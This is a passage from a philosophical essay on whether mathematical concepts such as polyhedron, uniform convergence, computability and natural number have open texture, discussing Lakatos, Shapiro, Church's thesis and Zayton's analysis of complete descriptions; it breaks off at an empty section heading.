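Abel recommended stating the theorems of the subject only for functions that one can write as power series, sums of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on. That is exception-barring, and like the retreat to convex solids it gives up many cases in which the theorem holds. In 1847 Philipp Ludwig Seidel went back to the proof. Let f be the limit and fₙ the nth function in the sequence. To show that f is continuous at a point x, we compare its values at x and at a nearby point y:

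|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(y)| + |fₙ(y) − f(y)|.

The middle term is small when y is close to x, because fₙ is continuous. The other two are small when n is large, but the n required may depend on y. The proof works if a single n will do for all the points near x, but Cauchy's statement of the theorem did not guarantee such an n.

The powers xⁿ (x, x², x³, …) on the interval from 0 to 1 show how Cauchy's theorem can fail. They converge to 0 for every x below 1 but stay at 1 when x is 1, so the limit has a break at 1. The first power to fall below 0.01 is the 44th at x = 0.9 and the 459th at x = 0.99. The required power keeps rising as x approaches 1, and no single power is below 0.01 for every x less than 1. Convergence is called uniform when, for any margin of error, a single n works for all points at once. Cauchy's theorem is correct with that condition added.

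Seidel had found a property that mathematicians had no name for, although Cauchy's argument depended on it. Lakatos thinks Seidel was also the first to state the general rule of finding the assumption at fault in a proof and making it a condition of the theorem. This supports the claim that analyzing a proof can produce useful concepts, here in a field more important than the study of crested cubes.

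But Currie reports that Lakatos later read the episode differently. In an essay on Cauchy, he argued that Cauchy had been working with an older conception of the number line, derived from Leibniz, and that by its standards the theorem was true and the proof was as good as an informal proof can be. On this reading, Seidel reinterpreted the theorem within a different theory rather than finding a mistake.

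### Objections to the reconstruction

Lakatos calls the dialogue a rational reconstruction, meaning that it tells the history as it might have gone if people had always acted for good reasons. His footnotes show how much the actual history differed. In the dialogue, the class starts with Cauchy's proof and then tests it against one solid after another. But Poinsot had noticed in 1809, two years before the proof, that the urchin violates the formula. Lhuilier did not know Cauchy's proof when he collected his exceptions. Gergonne did know it and praised it for not assuming convexity, but he did not ask what it assumed instead. De Jonquières produced his definitions almost eighty years after the counterexamples they were meant to exclude. Becker was the first to point out, in 1869, that Cauchy had tacitly assumed that every polyhedron is simple. For more than half a century, hardly anybody used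 the exceptions to learn about the proof, or the proof to learn about the exceptions.

Lakatos was unapologetic about this. After correcting a pupil's statement in a footnote, he adds that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". According to Currie, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Larry Laudan took such remarks to mean that a philosopher may invent a history and then test theories of rationality against it. Currie does not think this was Lakatos's real view. He reads the dialogue as a way of teaching rules of discovery, and for that purpose it makes sense to go from simple cases to complicated ones, whatever their historical order. He thinks Lakatos should have defended the rules on their merits and relied less on their agreement with history. Currie also asks, and the book does not answer, how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss managed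 without the method if, as Lakatos held, nobody practiced it before the 1840s.

Lakatos also disputes an earlier reading of Cauchy. The German mathematician Ernst Steinitz, who wrote a survey of the subject in the early twentieth century, thought that Cauchy must have noticed the exceptions and therefore stated the theorem only for convex polyhedra. Cauchy's proof does mention the convex surface of a polyhedron. Lakatos answers that in an 1812 paper Cauchy stressed that Euler's theorem holds for any polyhedron, while explicitly limiting three neighboring theorems to convex ones. This is good evidence that Cauchy did not intend the restriction. Lakatos prefers the explanation that solids with tunnels had not occurred to Cauchy as polyhedra. This is plausible but harder to establish, because it is a claim about what someone did not think of.

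Corfield (2002) makes a more general criticism of the method in *Argumentation and the mathematical process*. He admires Lakatos's description of how concepts stretch, but argues that proofs and refutations account only for changes to a concept's definition and leave out deeper theoretical change, especially radically new concepts. Uniform convergence is only a partial exception because, although it was new, it too began as a condition added to an existing theorem. The history of the tunnel fits Corfield's criticism better. Lakatos says that the modern way of counting tunnels came out of attempts to prove and refute Lhuilier's formula. But in a footnote he describes Becker as fascinated by the distinction between simply and multiply connected regions, which Bernhard Riemann had introduced in an 1851 dissertation on functions of a complex variable, not in an attempt to repair the definition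 of a polyhedron.

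## Shapiro and Roberts: rigorous definition closes a concept

Mathematicians no longer argue about whether a picture frame is a polyhedron. When they use the word in a paper, they specify which figures it covers, and the frame either meets that definition or does not. Shapiro thinks many other mathematical concepts also once had open texture, which rigorous definitions reduced until none seemed to remain. His examples include area, convergent series, derivatives and functions of a real variable. Functions also had monsters, such as curves that are continuous everywhere but so jagged that they have no slope at any point. If Shapiro is right, Waismann was wrong about the history of mathematics but may be right about the concepts mathematicians use now.

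Rigorous definitions trace every term back to a few basic ones. For example, a prime is a natural number greater than 1 that no natural number divides except 1 and itself. One number divides another if some multiple of the first equals the second. Multiplication is repeated addition, addition is repeated adding of 1, and axioms govern the operation of adding 1. If the basic terms have no open texture, the word *prime* has none either. Whether axioms can fix the meanings of the basic terms is disputed, but mathematicians have a strong reason to want them to.

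### Why proof needs closed concepts

Mathematicians cite old theorems and lemmas without proving them again, and each proof may rest on a hundred others. This works only if a lemma, once proved, stays proved. If a word in the lemma has open texture, somebody may describe an object that nobody had thought of, and mathematicians may decide that the word covers it. The lemma may then turn out false, which would put anything that rests on it in doubt. Shapiro and Roberts (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, therefore connect the resistance of mathematics to open texture with its reliance on proof. They argue that if its concepts were open, mathematicians "would have to constantly check every lemma used in every proof".

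This is different from the ordinary risk of error. An overlooked counterexample to a theorem about a closed concept shows that the theorem was false from the start and its proof contains a mistake. If the concept is open, the proof may be correct for every case anybody has considered, and whether it survives depends on a decision about the new one. Open texture in Horty's sense, in which further detail can always overturn the application of a concept, would be worse, since a theorem about a familiar object might fail just because somebody had learned more about the object. Classical logic rules this out, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when one adds more.

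The argument gives mathematicians a reason to close their concepts, but it does not show that they have succeeded. It may also exaggerate the harm if they have not. Good proofs have a property that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls convertibility, which means that a counterexample to the theorem leads to a counterexample to a particular step. Lakatos's lemma-incorporation depends on this property, as when the picture frame turned out to be a counterexample to the flattening step in Cauchy's proof. Once mathematicians add the missing condition to the theorem, they can look for later results that used the theorem without meeting the condition. Other kinds of evidence are not convertible. If a number passes a hundred randomized primality tests and somebody then factors it, nobody can tell from the test results what went wrong.

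Convertibility makes rechecking easier, but somebody still has to do it, and for the polyhedron this took more than fifty years. Even so, the difficulty of checking modern proofs threatens their reliability more than open texture does. The classification of the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and hardly anybody can check it all. New cases that force mathematicians to revise a concept are rare by comparison. Their rarity could mean that rigorous definitions have closed the concepts, or just that such cases take a long time to turn up.

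### What the word "computable" left unsettled

Computability is a better test than the polyhedron, because the crucial definitions all appeared within a few years and the people who proposed them discussed what they were doing. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a process that would decide, in a finite number of steps, whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. He later asked for a similar process to decide which formulas of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", are valid. Describing such a process would be enough to show that one exists, but proving that none exists requires knowing what counts as a process.

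In 1936, the American logician Alonzo Church proposed defining the functions that people can calculate by an effective procedure as the recursive functions. These are the functions one can build from very simple ones, such as adding 1, by a few fixed operations, which include substituting one function into another, defining each value from earlier values, and searching for the smallest number that meets a condition. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church’s Thesis*, recount that the logician Emil Post objected to calling this a definition. Post thought that Church had discovered something about the limits of human calculation, and that the word "definition" hid the need to keep verifying it. Church's student Stephen Kleene later called it a thesis. Church's thesis, or the Church-Turing thesis, is that the effectively computable functions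 are exactly the recursive ones.

According to Shapiro (2006), in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, the informal concept still had open texture in the early 1930s. For one thing, nobody had decided whether a function counts as computable if the calculation is too long for anybody to finish. The Ackermann function, named after the German mathematician Wilhelm Ackermann, is an example. One common version has three rules:

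A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)

A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n)).

Anyone who can add 1 can follow these rules, and A(2, 3) is only 9. But A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and the universe does not contain enough particles to calculate A(5, 5). In early debates about the thesis, some prominent mathematicians and logicians argued that certain recursive functions are not computable for this reason. Today these functions are usually considered computable, because computability sets no limit on time or paper as long as both are finite. Computer scientists study the time and memory a calculation needs separately, in complexity theory.

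It was also unclear how to treat partial functions, which have no value for some inputs. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers has no value for 3 − 5. On the standard definition, a partial function is computable if some algorithm gives the right value whenever there is one and gives no output otherwise, usually because it runs forever. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley objected in 2013 that a proper algorithm should also indicate when there is no value, for instance by stopping without an answer.

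The two definitions give different results. Let h(n) be 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops when it receives the number n as input, and let h(n) have no value if the program runs forever. On the standard definition h is computable, because one can run the program and print 1 if it stops. On Oliver and Smiley's definition h is not computable, because an algorithm for h would have to report every program that never stops, and the English mathematician Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no algorithm can do this.

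Shapiro replies that the older concept of computability did not favor either definition, and that the standard one proved more fruitful. Trying to list the computable functions shows why. Suppose that a list contains only functions with a value for every input, and that one can calculate the values of the nth function from n. Adding 1 to the value of the nth function at n then gives a computable function that differs from every function on the list, so the list was incomplete. If the list also contains partial functions, the new function may already be on it, say in position k, but this is not a contradiction because the function has no value at k. Logicians can therefore list all the computable functions if they include the partial ones and use the standard definition.

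The two definitions agree about functions that have a value for every input, so Oliver and Smiley's objection does not affect those functions. The objection shows that extending a concept to new objects may require a further decision even when nobody disputes how it applies to the old ones.

### Turing's analysis and the agreement of definitions

*What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) quotes a 1935 letter in which Church wrote that Kurt Gödel had regarded an early version of the proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Turing's 1936 paper changed Gödel's mind. Turing started with a person who calculates by following rules with pencil and paper, rather than with a class of functions.

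Such a person can use only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look almost the same. Turing thought only finitely many states of mind matter, for a similar reason. The person can take in only a limited number of squares on the paper at once, and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time. The squares might as well lie in a single row. A Turing machine works within these limits. It reads one square of a tape at a time and follows a finite table of rules for changing the symbol, moving along the tape or stopping.

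Turing showed that his machines compute the same functions as the lambda calculus, Church's notation for defining functions. Other logicians proved the same for the recursive functions and for definitions by Post and the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov. Most modern programming languages also compute exactly these functions if one ignores limits on time and memory. If each of these people had just chosen a convenient meaning for an unsettled word, it would be surprising that they all chose the same one.

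Dershowitz and Gurevich nevertheless consider this agreement weak evidence for the thesis. They quote the logician Georg Kreisel, who asked what rules out a systematic error, since all the definitions might omit the same functions. They are also unimpressed that nobody has found a counterexample, because Newtonian mechanics went unrefuted for much longer. An earlier attempt to characterize computability had failed. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions, which can be built without an open-ended search, and for some time people thought that they included every computable function. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that is plainly computable by rule but grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

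The agreement shows that the class of functions does not depend on the choice of formalism. That is good evidence against an arbitrary choice, but not against an error common to all the formalisms. Turing's analysis addresses this possibility more directly because it starts with what a person can do. Dershowitz and Gurevich consider it by far the strongest argument for the thesis, although they find some details debatable, including the claim that only finitely many states of mind matter.

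### The squeezing argument

Kreisel devised a way of proving that an informal concept covers exactly the same things as a formal one. As Smith (2010) explains in *Squeezing arguments*, one looks for an exact condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal concept and another that is clearly necessary. Such conditions are usually easy to find but achieve little. For example, any man over seven feet is tall, and any tall man is over five feet, but many men fall between the two limits. But occasionally a theorem shows that whatever meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one, so nothing falls between them and the informal concept has no unsettled cases.

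Kreisel applied this to valid arguments in first-order logic. Informally, an argument is valid if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. It is unclear exactly which reinterpretations count, for instance whether they may involve arbitrarily large collections of objects. But an argument with a proof in a standard system is certainly valid, and a valid argument certainly has no counterexample among the natural numbers. Any argument without such a counterexample has a proof, by a standard theorem of logic. The unclear cases therefore make no difference to which arguments are valid.

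Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church’s Thesis Again*, uses the same pattern for computability, keeping to functions that have a value for every natural number.

1. Every recursive function is algorithmically computable. A Turing machine can compute it, and the machine's table of rules is a set of simple instructions that a person could follow.
2. Every algorithmically computable function is computable in a very broad formal sense based on work by Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky in the 1950s.
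3. Every function that is computable in this broad sense is recursive. Each stage of the calculation is finite, so one can code it as a single number. A recursive function gives the code for each stage from the input and the number of steps taken. To find the answer, one searches for the point at which the calculation stops and decodes the result. Searching is one of the operations that recursive functions allow.

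If R is the set of recursive functions, A the set of algorithmically computable functions and K the set of functions computable in Kolmogorov and Uspensky's sense, then R ⊆ A ⊆ K ⊆ R, so all three sets are the same.

The second step is the hardest to justify. Turing's fixed tape is too restrictive for it, because people who calculate by hand add sheets of paper, throw some away and rearrange the rest. Kolmogorov and Uspensky allow a network of cells whose connections can change during the calculation. They require only a finite alphabet, a finite list of instructions, and limits on the number of connections per cell, the area one step can change and the distance attention can move between steps. The limits can be any size, so a single step might change a region as large as a galaxy.

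That would be absurd as a description of a simple step, but here the definition only has to leave nothing out. A procedure outside the definition would have to use infinitely many symbols, for example, or act on an unlimited area at once. A person with limited abilities could not carry out such a procedure even in principle.

The squeezing argument does not apply to the ordinary word *computable*. Smith distinguishes a rough idea of computability, based on familiar examples, from the more refined but still informal idea of an algorithm that a limited agent could follow given unlimited time and paper. The argument works only for the refined idea, because the rough one leaves too much undecided, including whether the calculation has to be feasible and whether a person or a machine has to perform it.

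Smith (2007), in *Church’s Thesis after 70 Years*, uses this distinction to criticize Shapiro's 2006 paper. He agrees that mathematicians had some freedom in refining the rough idea, but he thinks Shapiro moves too quickly to the formal definition, as if they had the same freedom there. The refined idea may already have determined which functions are computable. If so, the concept became closed when mathematicians decided to ignore limits on time and memory and to require simple steps, and Turing machines gave an exact description of a class that was already fixed. This supports the claim that sharpening can end open texture, but suggests that the decisive sharpening may come before any formal definition.

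### An axiomatic proof of the thesis

Gödel had suggested that one might state generally accepted properties of computation as axioms. Dershowitz and Gurevich do this and prove Church's thesis from four postulates:

1. An algorithm proceeds through a sequence of separate states, each of which determines the next.
2. Each state is a mathematical structure, meaning a set of objects with operations on them. Only the relations among the objects matter, and not what the objects are.
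3. A fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step requires an unlimited search of the current state.
4. Only undeniably computable operations are available at the start.

The first three postulates describe algorithms in general, including those that operate on complex numbers. Gurevich had already proved that for any algorithm that satisfies them, there is an idealized program, called an abstract state machine, that imitates it step by step. The fourth postulate excludes algorithms that start with a device that solves a problem no algorithm can solve, such as Hilbert's problem about equations. Dershowitz and Gurevich show that any numerical function computed under all four postulates is recursive. Since a state can be any mathematical structure, they don't have to assume, as Turing did, that a row of symbols can replace any diagram or table without loss.

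Boker and Dershowitz describe critics who say that such proofs only replace one thesis with another, namely that the postulates correctly describe effective computation. Defenders reply that every proof has to start from some assumptions. Smith adds that mathematicians already accept proofs about the informal concept. For example, textbooks treat it as a theorem that some algorithmically computable functions are not primitive recursive.

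Whether or not the result counts as a proof, it makes the claim that the concept is closed easier to test. A critic would have to describe a procedure that people accept as a traditional algorithm but that violates one of the postulates. The example must be a traditional algorithm because the postulates are designed to exclude procedures that use chance, vary continuously or take input from their surroundings between steps.

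### Kalmár and Rescorla

The Hungarian logician László Kalmár denied that any definition could fix the concept of effective calculability. He listed it among the concepts "the extension of which cannot cease to change during the development of Mathematics" (quoted in Boker and Dershowitz). He also listed provability by any correct means, which appears in his argument against Church's thesis.

For some computable functions f of two variables, no recursive function correctly decides, for every number p, whether f(p, y) is 0 for some y. For such an f, Kalmár proposed calculating f(p, 0), f(p, 1), f(p, 2) and so on while trying to prove, by any correct means, that none of them is 0. If this method always leads to an answer, Church's thesis is false. If it does not, then for some p none of the values is 0, but nobody can ever prove it. Kalmár found the second possibility hard to believe.

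The method is flawed because "try to prove it by any correct means" does not specify what to do next. Kleene made a similar point to Gödel, who had come to doubt that the number of states of mind is limited, because the mind keeps developing. An algorithm, Kleene replied, is a procedure that one mathematician can describe completely to another before anybody uses it. Kalmár may well be right that mathematicians will keep finding new methods of proof, but that suggests that *provable* is open, not that *computable by a procedure fixed in advance* is.

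Lakatos cited Kalmár's doubts as a rare case of someone taking seriously the possibility of a refutation in mathematics. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, concludes that the example fails, and that this casts doubt on Lakatos's general view because the case had seemed to support it. At least for effective computability, mathematicians have not had to widen the concept as Kalmár predicted.

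Michael Rescorla accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing explained what it means to compute a function on numbers. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (2007), he points out that Turing machines operate on strings of symbols, so somebody has to decide which string stands for which number. A simple choice is to let n strokes stand for n. But we could also choose a set X that contains infinitely many numbers and omits infinitely many, and let strings of even length stand for the members of X, in order, and strings of odd length for the other numbers.

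If X is the set of square numbers, for example, the strings with 0, 2, 4 and 6 strokes stand for 0, 1, 4 and 9, while those with 1, 3 and 5 strokes stand for 2, 3 and 5. A machine can then decide whether a number is in X by checking whether its string has an even length. The same method works for sets that no recursive function can decide, so Turing machines can compute non-recursive functions under strange notations.

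People could not use such a notation to calculate, because they would have no method for working out which number a string stands for. Rescorla therefore requires the notation to be computable. But this makes the explanation circular, because it uses the concept it was meant to explain.

One might instead require that some Turing machine can turn the string for any number into the string for the next number. This excludes the strange notation whenever X is undecidable. If the notation met the requirement, a machine could decide X by starting with the string for 0, counting up to any given number and checking the length of the resulting string. The requirement avoids the informal word *computable*, but somebody still has to explain why a notation must be suitable for counting. In any case, Rescorla's objection is about whether Turing analyzed the meaning of a concept. It doesn't identify a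 function whose computability is unsettled, so it is not evidence of open texture.

### What the polyhedron lacked

In 2025 Shapiro still called computability only "an arguably closed notion". The case for calling it closed is stronger than it was for the polyhedron at any point in Lakatos's history. Nineteenth-century definitions of the polyhedron admitted different solids, and several were responses to the latest exception. The definitions of computability started from different places, including arithmetic, the notation of functions and the behavior of a person with a pencil, but they admitted the same functions. People also agree more about what would count against Church's thesis. If somebody described a rule-based procedure that a person could follow to compute a non-recursive function, most people would probably give up the thesis, just as they gave up the idea that every computable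 function is primitive recursive.

Mathematicians have also kept asking about the same kind of object, functions on the natural numbers, while the word *algorithm* has become wider. Andreas Blass and Gurevich, in an essay that Smith reviews, say that it now covers procedures that interact with their surroundings and geometric procedures that do not work in separate steps. The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin have argued that interactive programs show that the thesis is false if applied to every kind of computation. One reply, which Boker and Dershowitz describe, is that such a program still computes an ordinary function in each round, from an input that includes the new message and a record of the program's current state. One can then ask whether a Turing machine could compute that function.

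Smith treats the newer kinds of algorithm as extensions of the original concept that don't affect the thesis about effectively computable functions. This is reasonable, but it means the concept is stable partly because mathematicians have kept a narrow technical phrase for the original idea while using the ordinary word more broadly. Similarly, *Euclidean triangle* can have a fixed meaning even if people apply *triangle* to new figures.

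Exact definitions of a concept can disagree, unlike those of computability. Shapiro's example is whether two collections have the same size. Euclid held that a whole is greater than any of its parts, so there should be fewer even numbers than natural numbers. But pairing each natural number n with the even number 2n leaves nothing over, which suggests that there are equally many. Under the usual theory, due to the German mathematician Georg Cantor, collections that can be paired in this way have the same size, so Euclid's principle fails for infinite collections. The philosopher Paolo Mancosu showed in 2009 that a consistent theory can instead keep Euclid's principle and drop the pairing test, although Shapiro finds it much less elegant and somewhat ad hoc. The two theories give definite but different answers about the even numbers, and the older use of "same size" supports both.

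## Tanswell and Zayton: what a formal definition leaves open

Cantor's definition of size does not settle whether people who spoke of "the same size" before him already meant what he defined. Even if Shapiro and Roberts are right that a rigorous definition produces a closed concept, mathematicians might still be working with a looser concept that the definition only partly captures.

The way mathematicians judge definitions suggests that definitions are often meant to capture a concept already in use. In *Definitions and Mathematical Knowledge*, Sereni (2024) describes how mathematicians write down conditions meant to capture an informal notion, check whether these exclude cases they want or include cases they don't, and adjust them. Nobody could find a definition too strict if it were the only source of the concept. Some definitions are arbitrary stipulations with no earlier use to match,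 but Sereni thinks the most interesting ones are not.

### The concepts mathematicians profess and the ones they use

In *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts*, Tanswell (2017) denies that defining mathematical concepts in set theory makes them safe from open texture. He was considering the philosopher Herman Cappelen's claim that there are no "safe spaces" for concepts. Mathematics looks like an obvious exception. Many mathematicians will say that numbers, functions and spaces are ultimately sets, governed by the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). Every mathematical concept would then have an exact definition in one formal language.

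Tanswell uses a distinction the philosopher Sally Haslanger drew for social categories. The manifest concept is the one people think they are applying, and the operative concept is the one they apply in practice. Suppose a school's rules count pupils as late if they arrive after 8:30, but the teachers mark them late only if they miss the roll call. The manifest concept of lateness is exact, while the operative one depends on when each teacher calls the roll. Tanswell argues that set theory supplies the manifest concepts of mathematics and that the operative ones are different.

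The natural numbers illustrate the difference. In John von Neumann's definition, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is {0, 1, 2}. In Ernst Zermelo's earlier definition, each number after 0 is the set whose only member is the number before it, so 3 is {2}. The number 1 is a member of 3 on von Neumann's definition but not on Zermelo's. Number theorists do not care which definition is right, and most would think the question silly. If their operative concept of 3 were one of these sets, the question would have an answer they ought to know. In some fields, set theory hardly appears even in the written proofs. In low-dimensional topology, for example, readers of published proofs often have to imagine deforming a pictured surface.

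This is good evidence that the two kinds of concept differ, but it does not show that the operative ones are open. Every question of arithmetic has the same answer under both definitions of 3, and *natural number* may be closed without being a concept of sets. The philosopher Zayton, who took up the subject in 2022, also points out that Tanswell's argument concerns what mathematicians currently do. Shapiro and Roberts could reply that rigor closes a concept whenever somebody uses the rigorous version.

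### Complete descriptions

Waismann based his exemption for mathematics on the claim that one can describe a mathematical object completely. Zayton gives the claim an exact form. Take a formal language with a fixed list of symbols. A formula φ(x₁, …, xₙ) of this language completely describes n objects if, for every other formula ψ(x₁, …, xₙ) of the same language,

φ ⊢ ψ or φ ⊢ ¬ψ,

where ⊢ means that one can derive what stands on the right from what stands on the left. (The formula φ must also be consistent, since everything follows from a contradiction.)

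Some formulas pass this test. Suppose the only symbol besides those of logic and identity is <, for "comes before". In the theory of dense linear orders without endpoints, the points form a single line, there is a point between any two, and there is no first or last point. Let φ(x, y) be the conjunction of these axioms and x < y. From φ one can derive that infinitely many points lie between x and y, and refute the claim that exactly five do.

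φ decides every such question. If it left some ψ undecided, there would be one order in which ψ is true of a pair of points x < y, and another in which it is false of such a pair. By a standard theorem of logic, we may assume that the points of each order can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Cantor showed how to match two such orders. We first match the two pairs. Then we take the first unmatched point in one order and give it a partner in the corresponding position in the other. A partner always exists, because there are points between any two points and before and after any point. We then do the same from the other order, and keep alternating. In the end every point has a partner and the matching preserves order, so a formula about order alone cannot be true of one pair and false of the other.

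The rational numbers and the real numbers both satisfy the axioms. The rational line has a gap where the real line has √2, but no sentence about the order of individual points expresses this difference. A description can therefore be complete in a limited vocabulary and still omit something important. If we add a symbol for "red", the same axioms don't decide whether any point is red.

First-order Peano arithmetic has symbols for 0, adding 1, addition and multiplication. Its axioms include an induction principle for each property that a formula can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Gödel proved in 1931 that if these axioms are consistent, they neither prove nor disprove some sentences. One of these sentences states, in a numerical code for proofs, that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms. If the axioms are true of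 the natural numbers, so is this sentence, but nobody can derive it from them.

The axioms also fit structures other than the natural numbers. In these nonstandard models, further "numbers" come after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, .... The collection of ordinary numbers contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, but it is not the whole model. First-order induction does not rule this out, because no formula in the language picks out exactly the ordinary numbers.

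Second-order Peano arithmetic excludes nonstandard models by stating induction for all collections of numbers, whether or not a formula defines them. This makes the theory categorical, meaning that all its models have the same structure. Given any two models, we can match their zeros, then the successors of their zeros, and so on. The matched elements of each model form a collection that contains zero and is closed under adding 1, so by induction they include every element. A sentence of arithmetic that is true in one model is therefore true in all of them.

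Zayton therefore considers a weaker definition of complete description, on which, for each ψ, either ψ is true whenever φ is or its negation is, even if nobody can derive it. Second-order arithmetic meets this definition but still fails the original one, because Gödel's theorem applies to every workable system of rules for second-order logic. The weaker definition presupposes that the phrase "all collections of numbers" has a definite meaning, which someone worried about the concept of a set may doubt. Tim Button and Sean Walsh avoid talk of models by proving inside second-order logic that any two systems satisfying the axioms match. Their proof gives some reason to think that arithmetic has the completeness Waismann wanted, but philosophers disagree sharply about what such theorems establish.

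None of these definitions quite captures open texture in Horty's sense, because classical logic rules out open texture of that kind whether or not a description is complete. If a proof begins "Let G be a group", nothing we later learn about G will make it stop being a group.

### Unprovable sentences and unsettled cases

Gödel's theorem does not show that arithmetical concepts are open, because a sentence can be undecided without any particular case being undecided. Waismann's reply about Goldbach's conjecture also applies here. For any particular number, one can derive from the axioms whether it codes a derivation of 0 = 1. The axioms fail to decide only the generalization that no number does.

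Someone could build the undecided sentence into a concept by defining a number as *lucky* if it is 7 and Peano arithmetic is consistent. Nobody can derive from the axioms that 7 is lucky. But this is a case of open texture only if nothing besides the axioms determines whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. Most mathematicians believe that every statement about the natural numbers is true or false whether or not any particular system decides it, and on that view 7 is either lucky or not. If arithmetical truth is just provability from chosen axioms, however, incompleteness does leave the case unsettled.

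A theory can also be incomplete even though its central concept is precisely defined. A group is a collection of things with an operation that combines any two of them into a third. The operation must be associative, there must be an identity element that leaves everything unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. These axioms do not determine whether the order of combination matters. Order matters when one rotates and flips a square, but not when one adds whole numbers. Mathematicians leave this open on purpose, so that both examples count as groups. Completeness is therefore too much to demand of closed concepts in general, although it may be right to demand it of a concept of one particular structure, such as the natural numbers.

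### Two ways for axioms to define

The exactness of a concept like *group* depends on how axioms give meaning to the words in them. Gottlob Frege complained to Hilbert that he could not tell from Hilbert's axioms for geometry whether his pocket watch was a point. Hilbert did not see this as a defect, because he wanted his theorems to hold of any objects that stand in the right relations to each other, even love, law and chimney sweeps. Frege's question has no answer for the watch by itself, and it is not obvious that such a concept is closed. Philosophers have since made Hilbert's idea precise in two ways, and Zayton asks what each implies for open texture.

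On the model reading, axioms define the class of structures that satisfy them. A whole system of objects and relations either satisfies the axioms or does not, but it makes no sense to ask whether a single object, such as the watch, is a point. This reading suits *group*, which applies to whole systems, better than *identity element*, which picks out a different thing in each group. But mathematicians usually explain a structure as a set with operations and relations, so what counts as a group depends on what counts as a set.

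The surreal numbers are an actual example of this dependence. John Conway described them in the 1970s, and they include the real numbers along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. They satisfy every group axiom under addition, but there are too many of them to form a set in ZFC. They are therefore not a group under the usual textbook definition, which requires a group to be a set with an operation. Conway called systems of this size Groups, with a capital letter to mark the difference. Specifying ZFC settles this case, but the same method will not fix the meaning of *set* in ZFC itself. That would require a class of structures satisfying the axioms of ZFC, and by another theorem of Gödel's, if those axioms are consistent, they cannot be used to prove that any such structure exists.

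The inference reading avoids sets. It takes the meaning of *identity element* to consist in what one may infer to and from sentences that contain the term. The axioms fix these inferences, but which ones they fix depends on the logic. In classical logic, one can derive at once that every computer program either eventually stops or runs forever. In intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, one cannot derive this from the corresponding axioms of arithmetic, because a proof would provide a method of telling which programs stop, and no such method exists. People who accept the same axioms but different logics would therefore mean different things by *number*.

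The result also depends on the vocabulary. The induction axioms of first-order Peano arithmetic cover only properties expressible in its own symbols. In practice, mathematicians use induction for any statement about numbers, whatever other words it contains. When Cauchy removed triangles from his network one at a time, for example, he in effect used induction on the number of triangles, although the formal language has no word for triangles or networks. Adding vocabulary can even make new theorems provable in the old vocabulary. For example, if we add a predicate for truth in arithmetic, with suitable axioms, and allow induction for statements that contain it, we can prove that the original axioms are consistent.

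### The price of closing a concept

Zayton concludes that rigor probably can produce closed concepts, especially on the inference reading, but that it does so by restricting them. The formal theory fixes a logic and a list of symbols. But the natural numbers people use can count anything, and mathematicians may reason about them in words not yet introduced. The preferred logic may also change if standards of rigor change. The closed concept may then be a replacement for the old one, with only an uncertain connection to it.

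If-thenism would make this harmless. On this view, mathematicians only work out what follows from axioms they have chosen, so each theorem means that *if* the axioms hold, then so does the conclusion. Choosing new axioms just starts another investigation. The view protects Shapiro and Roberts's claim about rigorous mathematics, but it explains little about why mathematicians reject some definitions as too strict or too loose. For an if-thenist, a definition of the polyhedron that excluded the cube would be less interesting than others but just as legitimate.

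Zayton also considers a reply based on the work of the philosopher Mark Wilson, who compares a concept to an atlas. Each map in an atlas shows one region and emphasizes some features over others, and people combine the maps according to their purposes. Imocrante and Zanetti give Wilson's example of hardness. Engineers use one test for metals and another for plastics, and the tests measure somewhat different properties, such as resistance to deformation. The word *hard* covers all of these properties, and nobody decided in advance how to extend it from one material to the next.

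Wilson finds the same pattern in mathematics. The square root of a positive number x is the positive number whose square is x. This rule can't be extended continuously to the whole complex plane. Suppose we start at 1, whose root is 1, and move counterclockwise around 0 on a circle of radius 1, letting the root change smoothly. At angle θ the root lies at angle θ/2, so after a full turn we are back at 1 but the root is now −1. We can define a continuous square root function on any part of the circle, but not on the whole circle. Mathematicians deal with this by replacing the plane with a surface of two connected sheets, on which one full turn leads to the other sheet and a second leads back. Nothing in the rule for positive numbers indicated that the square root would be most naturally defined on such a surface.

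On this account, a formal theory of groups covers one patch of the ordinary concept rather than replacing it. Other patches include groups in a particular set theory and the "group objects" of category theory, which need not have elements. Some results carry over from patch to patch. In first-order logic, for example, whatever is true in all models of some axioms is also derivable from them, so it doesn't matter which notion of consequence one studies. Results may not carry over when the logic is changed to intuitionistic logic. The reply explains how a closed theory can still be about the familiar concept, but it requires conceding that the concept as a whole has no fixed boundary, which is close to Waismann's view of *number* as a family of concepts.

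### Vecht's criterion

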